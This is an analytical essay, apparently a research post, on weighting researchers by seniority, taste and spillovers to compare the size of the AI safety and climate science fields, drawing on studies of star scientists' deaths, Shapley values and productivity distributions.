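The model gives a rough factor for adjusting a researcher's quality weight for taste. If s = 1 and a researcher with r = 0.4 counts as 1, a researcher with r = 0.6 counts as 1.36 and one with r = 0.2 counts as 0.73. Applying this factor to a weight based on a long publication record would count taste twice, because the record already includes the results of the researcher's past choices. The factor is therefore useful mainly for people with few papers, who make up most of the researchers in AI safety.

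### Whether projects vary more in a young field

Taste matters more where s is larger, and there is a good argument that s is larger in AI safety than in climate science. In a mature field like climate science, supervisors, reviewers and funders discard many of the bad projects before anyone starts on them. A student who chooses badly from the rest will probably still produce a measurement or a model comparison that somebody can use. In AI safety, a project might start a new line of work, or the next generation of models might make it irrelevant.

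The field's leaders have changed their minds about which projects are worth doing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team gave up the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to work it can test on today's models, using measurable tasks that stand in for important safety problems. If the new view is right, some projects that capable people recently thought excellent were much less valuable than they believed. Such a large reversal seems less likely in a field like sea-level measurement.

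The data give less support for a difference in s, because project values seem to vary a great deal in mature fields too. In the model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physicists, citations to papers by the same person have a standard deviation of 0.96 on a log scale. Some of this variation is chance that no judgement could have foreseen, and citations are a poor measure of value, but the figure suggests that s could be about 1 even in one of the most mature sciences. Shared agendas can also hide variation. If a whole agenda is mistaken, its projects will look about equally good and all be worth little, and the valuable project will be one nobody proposed.

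The more serious objection is that researchers in a young field probably have worse judgement, and so a lower r. They have few finished projects to learn from, and some of their questions are about AI systems that do not exist yet. The gain depends on r multiplied by s, so a field with s = 1.5 and r = 0.4 has the same gain, 2.5, as one with s = 1 and r = 0.6. Projects probably do vary more in AI safety, but it doesn't follow that researchers there get more out of their taste. An s of 1 for both fields seems a fair starting point, with 1.5 as a high value for AI safety. At 1.5, the taste factors of 0.73 and 1.36 become 0.63 and 1.6.

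### Estimates of the gap between median and top researchers

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, quantifies differences in research taste to forecast how quickly AI could take over AI research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), earlier models with a similar aim, such as Tom Davidson's, split the research into many tasks and forecast how much more computation automating them all would take. The AI Futures Project also models taste, which determines how much progress a researcher gets from a given amount of experimental computing.

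*AI 2027* put the taste of the best researchers at its fictional company at about 3 times the median. The project's later model uses 3.7 times the median for a top researcher, who is about three standard deviations above it. Each standard deviation then multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3), or 1.55, so taste is lognormal with σ = 0.44. Under this distribution, the top 1% of researchers would have 2.9% of the total taste, and the mean would be only 1.1 times the median.

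Taste alone, with a σ of 0.44, is much less unequal than citations, which have a σ of about 0.9 among career researchers. It could still be a large part of what researchers themselves contribute. Removing luck and resources lowers the σ for citations to 0.64, and taste would account for nearly half of the remaining variance. The σ for taste is also close to 0.46, the spread of the personal factor that Sinatra and colleagues inferred from physicists' citations. The two estimates use unrelated methods, so the match is mildly reassuring, though it could easily be a coincidence.

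The evidence for 3.7 is weak. A survey of 12 people supports the assumption that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. Their answers implied about the same gain per standard deviation from the median to the top as from the 90th percentile to the top. One of the model's developers advises taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt".

In the ten-project model, a single choice also can't easily produce a 3.7-fold gap. With s = 1, r would have to rise by 0.85, for example from 0.1 to 0.95. The gap becomes plausible if s is closer to 2 or if a project involves several choices.

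The model averages taste across a company's staff, which probably understates the importance of the best researchers. One reader objected that the top 0.3% contribute more than their share of the average because they set research directions for everyone else. The developer replied that the team had meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time.

### Expert agreement on AI safety proposals

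In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They first had to measure how much the researchers agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each prompt. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

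Before the discussions, two researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on which was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Talking to a partner did not bring researchers closer to people outside the conversation, as members of different pairs agreed 49% of the time afterwards. This agreement improved only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, which made up less than a fifth of the total.

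For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree about which proposal is better 77% of the time. Because few researchers had rated both proposals in a pair, that estimate often combines one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where at least one other researcher had rated both, they found 83% agreement.

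The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the others did about as well as chance. Fable 5 matched 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies it matched only about a quarter on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a prompt. On those 18, the models tended to favour the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this.

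Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

The test may also be unusually hard for models. Opus 4.6 helped to write and filter the proposals, so those that remained had already passed one model's judgement and probably differ in ways that models tend to miss. The filter may have made the task harder for people too, if it removed the obviously bad proposals. Researchers would probably agree more often about the full range of ideas people in the field have.

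### When experts share an error

Under some assumptions, the agreement rates can be turned into estimates of r. Suppose each expert's judgement has a correlation of r with the true value, and their errors are independent. Two experts' judgements then have a correlation of r² with each other, and they agree on a random pair with probability

½ + arcsin(r²)/π.

Agreement of 53% implies an r of about 0.3, and 68% implies about 0.73. The 0.3 estimate is very rough, because given sampling error the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

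Both estimates are too high if the experts make the same mistakes. Two experts who overrate the same fashionable method will agree about it and both be wrong. In the extreme case, experts could agree 68% of the time even with an r of zero. Shared errors are likely in AI safety, where many researchers came through the same few fellowships and read the same authors. Baig's ten researchers came from just two organisations. Before their pivot, members of Nanda's team would presumably have agreed about many proposals and, by their current standards, often been wrong.

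Researchers sometimes disagree for reasons other than taste. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to attribute 37% of disagreements to misreadings, confusing text, ambiguity about the prompt, or one researcher not knowing about earlier work. Different expectations about what would work accounted for 23%, and different views of importance, tractability and novelty for 21%. More time and better writing would remove many of the 37%, but not the other disagreements.

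If errors are mostly independent, researchers can make up for poor taste by asking each other for their judgements. If four experts each have an r of 0.3, their average judgement has an r of about 0.54, which raises the typical gain from 1.6 to 2.3 when s is 1. A researcher with mediocre taste and three honest colleagues could then choose better projects than a researcher with good taste who works alone. This is a reason to keep individual taste factors close to 1 in fields where people discuss their plans. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the researchers share.

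### Measuring taste in other ways

MATS, the AI safety fellowship, tested about 390 applicants to its summer 2026 programme directly by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares their results with mentors' rankings. Even a close match would show only that the exercise measures something mentors want. The rankings are expert opinions formed before the fellows have done any of the research, so they can't show whether high scorers choose better projects.

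Other tests replace opinion with what happened to the work later, but each measure has its own problem. *TastyBench* tests how well models predict how quickly papers will collect citations. Models close to the frontier did badly, but the benchmark's creators suspect that citations are a flawed proxy for good project choice. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. Soundness is easier to judge than importance, but a sound project may not be worth doing.

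The cleanest test of research taste uses experimental results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste as the ability to pick problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measures only the last two. An AI model or a human expert receives a machine learning problem and decides which experiments to run, while a separate AI agent writes all the code. Each participant has 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A participant who reaches a given score in 10 hours counts as having twice the taste of one who needs 20. This measure almost entirely excludes coding skill and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what makes a good experiment.

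Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. So AI already has better taste than the experts tested when the problem is fixed and a score arrives within hours. TASTE tests judgment about which safety problem is worth working on, and the best model scored 17 points below the estimate for humans. A researcher could easily have one of these abilities without the other.

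### Taste when AI does the experiments

Automation makes a researcher's output depend more on taste, because it shrinks differences in technical skill but not differences in taste. Suppose a project takes one week to choose and nine weeks to carry out, and AI tools cut the nine weeks to one. The researcher can then do five times as many projects, and she spends half her time choosing them instead of a tenth. A colleague with equally good taste who used to need 18 weeks for the experiments was about half as productive as she was. If the tools cut his 18 weeks to one as well, he becomes as productive as she is.

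But experiments that are easy to run can also replace taste. If she can run all ten of her candidate projects and measure which worked best, she finds the best one however poor her judgement was. With s = 1, her typical gain over a random pick is 4.7, the same as for somebody with perfect judgement. If nobody can score the results, she finishes ten projects but is no better at telling which of them matters. Whether automation makes human taste scarcer therefore depends on how easily the field can check its results.

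Much of the recent evidence comes from work that is easy to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This result counts against the view that people will always supply the ideas while AI carries them out. However, people had already decided that deception was worth reducing and how to measure it, and taste may matter most in those choices.

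In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one's supervision. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, they had recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose. They did best when a person gave each agent a different direction, because agents left to themselves tended to converge on the same ideas. But their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when researchers tried it on a production model.

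These results make it hard to count a field's researchers. It is better to count only people, and multiply their weights by a factor for how much AI raises their output, than to add agent-hours to the headcount as FTEs. At 2,000 hours a year, 800 agent-hours would add 0.4 FTE. But agents that run on the same model tend to make the same errors and pursue the same ideas, so a hundred of them add far less variety than a hundred people would.

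If that factor is the same in both fields, it cancels out of the comparison. It is probably larger in AI safety, where many experiments are entirely code, than in climate science, where part of the work is collecting observations as the weather happens. If AI doubled output per person in AI safety and raised it by 20% in climate science, the ratio of climate researchers to technical AI safety researchers would fall from 130 to 78. Within AI safety, the factor would be largest for people with big computing budgets, most of whom work at the large companies.

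Any such factor will go out of date quickly. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the leading models' computing advantage over the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that improvements in AI's research taste alone would be enough to cause runaway AI progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that taste on eight quickly scored tasks carries over to frontier research.

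## Accounting for a few leading researchers

A quality-adjusted headcount weights each researcher separately for seniority and taste, then adds up the weights. This assumes that each person would produce the same amount regardless of who else was in the field, so it goes wrong when a leading researcher's ideas, data or advice change what other people produce.

### A leader and two dependants

Suppose a field has three researchers. Lena produces 2 units of research a year, with or without the others. Ana and Ben would each produce 1 without Lena, but they each produce 3 with her, because they use her methods and she finds mistakes in their work. Together the three produce 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 units a year.

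| | Output alone | Observed output | Removal loss | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

Weights based on what each person could do alone add up to 4, so they leave out half of the field's output. Weights based on observed output add up to the right total but make Lena look like the least valuable of the three.

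A person's removal loss is how much the field's output would fall without them. Ana and Ben would produce 2 without Lena, so her removal loss is 6. Lena and Ben would produce 5 without Ana, so Ana's is 3, and Ben's is also 3. This correctly ranks Lena first, but the three losses add up to 12, which is 50% more than the field produces. The total is too high because each spillover of 2 needs both Lena and the person she helps, so it counts in full towards both of their removal losses.

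The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids the double counting. Imagine that the researchers join the field one at a time, and credit each with the output added on arrival. A person's Shapley value is the average of that addition over all possible orders of joining. If v(S) is the output of a group S, the value for person i is

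φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)].

Three people can join in six orders. Lena adds 2 in the two orders where she comes first, 4 in the two where she comes second (her own 2 and another 2 from the person already there), and 6 in the two where she comes last, so her average is 4. Ana adds 3 in the three orders where Lena has already joined and 1 in the other three, so her average is 2, as is Ben's. The three averages add up to 8 because the additions total 8 in every order. When all spillovers run between pairs of people, a shortcut is to credit each person with what they would produce alone plus half of every spillover they give or receive.

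Removal losses can also add up to less than the total value produced. If Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, each has a removal loss of zero, while their Shapley values split the credit equally.

The weights in a quality-adjusted headcount must add up to the field's total. Both observed output and Shapley values meet this requirement. Adding Lena's spillovers to everyone's observed output would count them twice, since Ana's observed output of 3 already includes Lena's help. Removal losses are the right measure for deciding how hard to try to keep Lena, but they are not suitable for summing into a headcount.

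*Superstar Economists* (Hsieh, König and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of economists' coauthorship network to rank them by removal loss. The economists with the largest removal losses are not necessarily the most cited. In the model, people work harder on a project when their coauthor is more productive, and less hard on their projects with others. Lena's time is limited in the same way. Suppose her help is worth 3 to a dependant if she has only one, but 2 to each if she has both Ana and Ben. If Ana is removed, the field then loses 2 rather than 3, because Ben gets more of Lena's attention.

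The loss from removing a researcher also depends on how long others have to adjust. If Ana and Ben can eventually replace half of the help Lena gave them, the loss from removing her falls from 6 to 4. If her absence also attracts a newcomer who produces 3, the loss falls to 1.

### Coauthors after a star's death

Nobody can observe what Ana would have produced without Lena. The best available evidence comes from cases where a leading researcher disappears for reasons unrelated to the state of her field.

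In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, and identified 112 who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They then followed 5,267 of their coauthors, all on medical school faculties, and compared them with similar coauthors of elite scientists who had not died. They counted each coauthor's papers, giving more weight to those in highly cited journals.

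A coauthor's output fell by 8.2% after the star's death, or by 5.3% excluding papers written with the star. The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years, and output did not recover. If grief were the cause, the decline would probably have appeared sooner and then faded. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors took a few years to use up the star's last ideas, and that some felt the loss only when they next applied for a grant.

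Most of the details suggest that coauthors lost the star's ideas rather than the star's influence. Output fell by about 17% among the quarter of coauthors whose own work was closest to the star's in subject, compared with 6.5% among the rest. (The study gives the extra loss for close coauthors as 12.2%, but its coefficient implies 10.9%.) Coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Output fell by 11% among coauthors who lost one of the most heavily cited stars and by 3% among those who lost a less cited one, while the size of the star's grants made little difference. Several of these differences have borderline statistical significance, and the study could not rule out that some stars had helped their coauthors by influencing journal editors.

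The average star had 47 coauthors, so a loss of 5% per coauthor adds up to the output of about 2.5 coauthors. The stars had published about 140 papers each by the time they died and the coauthors about 88, so the star's own output was worth roughly 1.6 coauthors. These figures give the star a removal loss of 4.1 and a Shapley value of about 2.9. Both are somewhat too high, because a lost paper that two of the star's former coauthors would have written together is counted twice. Still, it seems plausible that a star's effect on colleagues is about as large as the star's own research, especially since the study mostly leaves out students and postdocs.

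### Scientists expelled from Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors. About 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant, lost their posts within two years. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost none.

Waldinger (2010) used this difference in *Quality matters* to measure how much professors matter to their PhD students. He measured department quality by professors' average citations. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations per student, compared with an average of about 11.

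Professors who kept their jobs seem to have been no less productive after colleagues in their departments were dismissed. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012) found no effect on physicists, chemists or mathematicians, even when the dismissed colleagues were very good. But an earlier analysis of the same dismissals found that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. These losses are larger than those after the deaths of American stars, which is evidence against the view that only stars have spillovers. Perhaps German coauthors worked together more closely than the American ones, most of whom had not written a paper with the star for years.

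*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) found that when a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower for a long time. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to wartime bombing temporarily reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. Losing stars reduced output much more than losing other scientists, because stars attract other successful scientists.

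So a leading researcher may do little for established colleagues nearby but a lot for her students, coauthors and department's ability to hire. The effect on hiring is easy to miss in a headcount. If Ana and Ben joined the field only because Lena was there, her removal loss is the full 8.

### How leading researchers hold a field back

The studies of coauthors and students cover people who were close to a star. They leave out anyone who stayed away because of her.

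In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for these people after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. They used an algorithm that groups papers by wording and keywords to identify 3,076 small subfields in which the stars had been working, and compared them with subfields whose stars had not died. Because the algorithm ignores citations and coauthorship, it also finds people who work on a star's topics but don't know the star.

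After a star died, her former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more, so the collaborators' decline alone doesn't show whether the subfield shrank. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so their decline reduced the subfield's output by about 2%, while the increase from others raised it by nearly 8%. The net change was a gain of about 5%, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero and excludes the loss of the star's own papers.

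The extra papers were unusually good. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase. Most of the extra papers' authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. The papers addressed the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas, and often cited none of its earlier papers.

Few stars were in a position to keep rivals out directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that a dominant figure's presence is enough to discourage outsiders, and the increase was indeed larger after the deaths of more heavily cited stars (13%, compared with 4%). A star's allies may also keep outsiders away after the star's death. Among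 the more heavily cited stars, the increase was 22% in subfields whose papers covered a wider range of topics and 7% in tightly focused ones, although this difference was not statistically significant.

A leading researcher probably both helps and harms a field because others organise it around her questions and methods. Those who share her approach work faster, while those with a different one expect a poor reception. Whether the field gains overall depends partly on how good her ideas still are. The largest increases came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum.

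The newcomers did not publish more in total. They wrote papers in the star's subfield instead of papers they would have written elsewhere, so biomedical science as a whole may have gained little. But the number of researchers working on one problem does rise when someone moves to it from another subject. A machine learning researcher who switches to AI safety adds to the effort there even if she writes no more papers than before.

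The collapse of the Soviet Union provides evidence on the opposite case, in which leading researchers arrive instead of disappearing. Over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared Americans whose research overlapped the newcomers' specialities with those whose research did not. Output fell among those in the overlapping areas, who should have gained most if spillovers had dominated. They also became more likely to move to weaker institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' papers made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

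Competition for a limited number of university posts would explain much of this, and it would not apply in a field where jobs grow as quickly as the supply of good researchers. But jobs were probably not the whole explanation. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians moved away from the areas that had received many émigrés, and attributed this to diminishing returns there. Adding the émigrés' quality weights to the Americans' would therefore have overstated how much American mathematics gained from the émigrés' arrival.

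### The Ortega hypothesis

These experiments bear on an older dispute about who moves science forward. In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of mediocre people. Sociologists later called this the Ortega hypothesis. On this view, progress comes from many ordinary contributions, and a raw headcount is a fair measure of a field. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that top scientists build mainly on one another.

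Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's claim in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by looking at whom physicists cited in their best papers, and found that they mostly cited eminent physicists. The Coles concluded that a small number of physicists contribute to progress through their publications, and suggested that physics might advance just as fast with fewer people. Both studies by Azoulay and his co-authors of the deaths of star scientists cite this work as a reason for concentrating on the elite.

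Concentrated citations are weak evidence for the Newton hypothesis, however, because highly cited authors get most of the citations by definition, whether or not the people citing them are eminent. A better test is whether top papers rely on other top papers more than ordinary papers do. In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010), Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff tested this on papers published in 2003 across the natural, health and social sciences, and found that highly cited papers cited earlier highly cited work more often. This supports the Newton hypothesis, but the pattern could also arise because papers on busy subjects tend to cite well-known work and to attract more citations themselves.

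The main evidence for Ortega's view is that citations miss much of what researchers use. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read 15 papers on the history of genetics and worked out which earlier sources each had drawn on. The papers cited only about 30% of those sources. If researchers are more likely to leave out routine work than famous work, citation counts will exaggerate how much science depends on famous work.

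Even perfect citations would not justify the Coles' suggestion about shrinking physics. A researcher who cites only Lena may still need Ana to run the experiments or check the results. In the three-person field, everyone might cite Lena, yet losing Ana would remove 3 of the 8 units. Reducing a field to its leaders would also require someone to identify them in advance, while they are still among the ordinary researchers, and admissions committees and grant panels are not nearly good enough at that.

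The evidence supports something between the two hypotheses. Top work draws on other top work, and losing a star does lasting damage to the people closest to her ideas. But coauthors of average quality also produce spillovers, and after a star died, outsiders with no standing in her subfield wrote some of its best papers.

### Manabe's model and Jones's temperature records

Climate science has depended heavily on individual researchers at different stages of its growth. In 1967, when only a handful of groups ran computer models of the atmosphere, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published a calculation of how carbon dioxide affects temperature. Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air in which convection carried heat upwards. Relative humidity was held constant, so warmer air contained more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. In the model, doubling carbon dioxide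 warmed the surface by about 2.4°C and cooled the stratosphere.

A few years earlier, Fritz Möller had calculated a far larger warming by balancing the flows of energy only at the surface. Manabe and Wetherald avoided this extreme result by balancing them for the whole column of air. Their paper topped a 2015 poll of IPCC authors on the most influential papers in climate science, and Manabe shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2021.

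Somebody else would probably have made an equally good calculation, but it could have taken a long time because so few people were trying. When the United States National Academy of Sciences assessed the question in 1979, it relied on models from only two groups, Manabe's and James Hansen's. If the calculation would otherwise have come five years later, and the result stayed useful for 50 years, Manabe and Wetherald's counterfactual contribution was about a tenth of the result's value. That is far more than the 1% or so for winning a race by three months. The five-year delay is a guess, but it illustrates why leading researchers can matter most when a field is tiny.

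Climate science is a much larger field, and many of its researchers depend on Phil Jones's work. Jones, of the University of East Anglia, ranks second in the Cosmos 500 with 66,375 citations. He helped to create CRU TS, a gridded record of temperature, rainfall and other measurements, and HadCRUT, a global temperature record going back to 1850. Other researchers use these records to separate human influences on the climate from natural ones. Tim Osborn, who succeeded Jones as director of the Climatic Research Unit, told Carbon Brief that the records "underpin" many key areas of climate science. Even if the average study that relies on Jones's work cites five of his papers, his citations come from more than 13,000 studies.

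Those studies need temperature records, but not necessarily Jones's. HadCRUT is one of a handful that the World Meteorological Organization uses to track global warming. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the existing records, led Berkeley Earth, a project that rebuilt the land temperature record from more stations and found nearly the same warming. So without Jones's work, climate science would probably still have had a good global temperature record, perhaps some years later and with fewer independent checks. Jones's records also best illustrate Ortega's point, since they combine readings by thousands of weather observers whom almost nobody cites.

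Neither man's past work belongs in a count of current effort. The 1967 model would remain in the literature even if Manabe's whole group had retired. The records continued after Jones handed over his unit in 2016, although he still helps with the monthly updates to CRU TS. A citation-based weight would credit Jones this year for decades of data collection. His removal loss is probably much smaller today than in the 1980s, because he and his colleagues built records that other people can maintain.

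### Dependence on research leads in AI safety

There is little documented evidence for the claim, often made by people in AI safety, that a few researchers set the direction for everyone else. Many of the organisations on McAleese's list are so small that they could hardly continue without their founder. Only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, which concentrates funding decisions. But mentoring is fairly spread out, at least at MATS, which has more than one mentor for every two fellows. Nobody appears to have measured what happens to other people's output when a leading AI safety researcher leaves.

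The clearest single case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to work on similar problems. The team evidently depended on its leaders or on their standing within the company, but most of its members stayed in the field. The case is much weaker evidence than a sudden death would be, because Leike left after disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities, and that conflict could have ended the team by itself.

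Claims about a shortage of leaders and founders rest on anecdotes. Employers report a shortage of senior people who can supervise others, but dozens of competent people could provide that supervision, so these reports don't show that the field relies on a few irreplaceable people. Nanda's account of how his team changed its research agenda shows that one group can redirect itself, but it doesn't measure how many other researchers followed.

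The biomedical results give a rough idea of how much output AI safety might lose if a leading researcher left. Suppose the researcher has a weight of 5 and as many coauthors as the average star, 47, each with a weight of 1. If the coauthors' output fell by 8.2%, the total loss would be 5 + 3.9 = 8.9, or about 1.5% of a field of 600. Spillovers would have to be about 6.5 times as large as in biomedicine for one departure to reduce the field's output by even 5%. They may well be larger in AI safety, since a young field has fewer textbooks and shared tools, and students seem to gain more from a leader than established coauthors do. Losing ten leaders at once could also reduce output by more than ten times as much as losing one, because a researcher who loses one adviser can usually turn to another.

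A leading figure might hold AI safety back as well, but the studies of star deaths provide little evidence of how much. The subfields that drew the most newcomers after a star's death were the least tightly focused, and fewer of their researchers were one another's coauthors. AI safety seems to share the first trait but not the second, and all the subfields studied were more mature. Azoulay and colleagues caution that control by a few leaders may help a field at its inception, when shared assumptions and methods allow people to build on one another's work.

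## Calculating a quality-adjusted headcount for two fields

A quality-adjusted headcount doesn't require a separate weight for every researcher in a field, because the average weight is enough:

Q = N · f · w · b

Here N is the number of people, f is the average share of the year they spend on the subject, and w is their average quality weight on their field's own scale. The factor b converts that scale to the other field's. If both fields are measured on the climate science scale, b is 1 for climate science. For AI safety, b is the number of climate researchers of a given weight who would do as much as one AI safety researcher of the same weight.

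The first step in using the formula is to define the two fields equally broadly and convert names into FTEs. McAleese's AI safety count is already in FTEs, so its f is 1. The next step is to divide each field into trainees, trained researchers and senior researchers, and average their weights. Where individual records exist, weights based on them are better, and a random sample of each field is enough. The hardest term to estimate is b, because almost no recorded information about researchers means the same thing in both fields.

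### Why skew alone changes little

If two large fields draw their researchers from the same distribution, their average weights will be nearly the same however unequal the researchers are. For a lognormal distribution, the standard error of the total, as a share of the expected total, is

√(exp(σ²) − 1) ÷ √N.

| Lognormal spread (σ) | 10 people | 100 people | 600 people | 80,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
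| 0.64 | 22% | 7% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 11% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 1.3 | 66% | 21% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 1.54 | 99% | 31% | 13% | 1.1% |

Even if σ is 1.54, the highest spread in professors' beliefs about their own productivity, the error for 600 people is 13%. The raw ratio of 80,000 to 600 is 133, and the ratio of total output would usually be between about 118 and 153. This range is small compared with the uncertainty about the number of climate researchers. The column for 100 people also gives the error from weighting a random sample of 100 researchers and applying their average weight to the whole field. If σ is 0.9, that error is 11%.

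In a field of ten people, the error can be as large as the total. Most such fields would produce less than expected and a few would produce far more, so anyone comparing very small fields should assess the people individually.

The rule can also fail when tails are very heavy. If output follows a power law with a tail exponent of 2 or less, its variance is infinite and the formula no longer applies. With an exponent of 1, as in Lotka's inverse-square law, even the average depends on the size of the field, because the most productive people in a larger field produce more. If the most productive author in a field of N people writes about 0.61N papers, the average is about 3.9 papers in a field of 600 and 6.9 in a field of 80,000. The larger field's total output would then be about 230 times the smaller field's, instead of 133 times. Real tails seem to be thinner than this. The exponents for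 professors' productivity and for the leading climate authors were between 2 and about 3.3, and the most productive chemists in Lotka's own data wrote far fewer papers than his law predicts.

A difference between the distributions matters much more. Suppose the median researcher is equally good in both fields, but σ is 0.9 in one and 1.3 in the other. The average is exp(σ²/2) times the median, so it is 55% higher in the more unequal field, and adding people would not remove that gap.

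The standard errors also assume that researchers succeed or fail independently. If a third of a field works on an agenda that turns out to be worthless, the field loses about a third of its output whether it has 600 people or 60,000.

### Price's law and the growth of a field

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) found that the number of technical researchers was growing exponentially and could reach 1,000 by the end of the 2020s. One argument in the forum discussion was that under Price's rule, by which the square root of the number of contributors does half the work, exponential growth in researchers would bring only linear growth in output.

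Even if Price's rule is right, the claim of linear growth is mathematically wrong. Suppose √N people do half the work and each of them always produces the same amount, a. Total output is then 2a√N, which grows exponentially if N does, because the square root of an exponential is another exponential. If a field's headcount grows by 21% a year, its output grows by 10% a year.

There is also no reason to hold *a* constant. Price's rule describes how a field's output is divided, not how large the total is. A field of 100 people who write 100 papers obeys the rule if ten of them write 50, or five each. A field of 10,000 people who write 10,000 papers obeys it if 100 of them write 5,000, or 50 each. The second field has 100 times as many people as the first and produces 100 times as many papers.

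Lotka's law fits real fields better than Price's rule, and the forum discussion ended in its favour. It also shows more simply how output grows with headcount. The number of people with x papers is C/xⁿ, and adding researchers from the same distribution only raises C. Paul Nicholls, who tested Price's rule on 50 data sets, found that n was about 2.5 in the sciences and humanities. At that value, the average is 1.95 papers per author at any field size, so doubling the number of authors doubles the number of papers.

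Growth could still bring diminishing returns for other reasons. New recruits may be less able than earlier ones, duplicate one another's work, or find that the easy problems are gone. The neglectedness argument assumes logarithmic returns, which turn exponential growth in people into linear growth in progress, but the distribution of papers among authors in a single year can't establish that assumption. Someone in the same discussion mentioned instead that new researchers take years to become productive. With 21% annual growth and a four-year delay, output would be 47% of what the current headcount suggests, but it would still grow by 21% a year.

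### Putting two fields on one scale

Bibliometricians often divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year, because a count of 20 may be high in one subject and ordinary in another. This is sensible for comparing people within a field, but it sets every field's average score to 1, which removes the difference between fields that b is meant to measure. Suppose climate papers average 20 citations and AI safety papers average 10. A climate paper with 40 citations and an AI safety paper with 20 both score 2. If every AI safety paper became twice as good and twice as cited, the field's average would rise to 20 and the second paper's count to 40, so its score would still be 2.

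Percentile ranks have the same defect, since a tenth of every field is in its own top tenth. The weights that adjust a researcher's record for luck have it too, because they start from her citations relative to the field's average. These weights are useful for dividing a field's output among its members, but a Q calculated from them alone equals the raw headcount.

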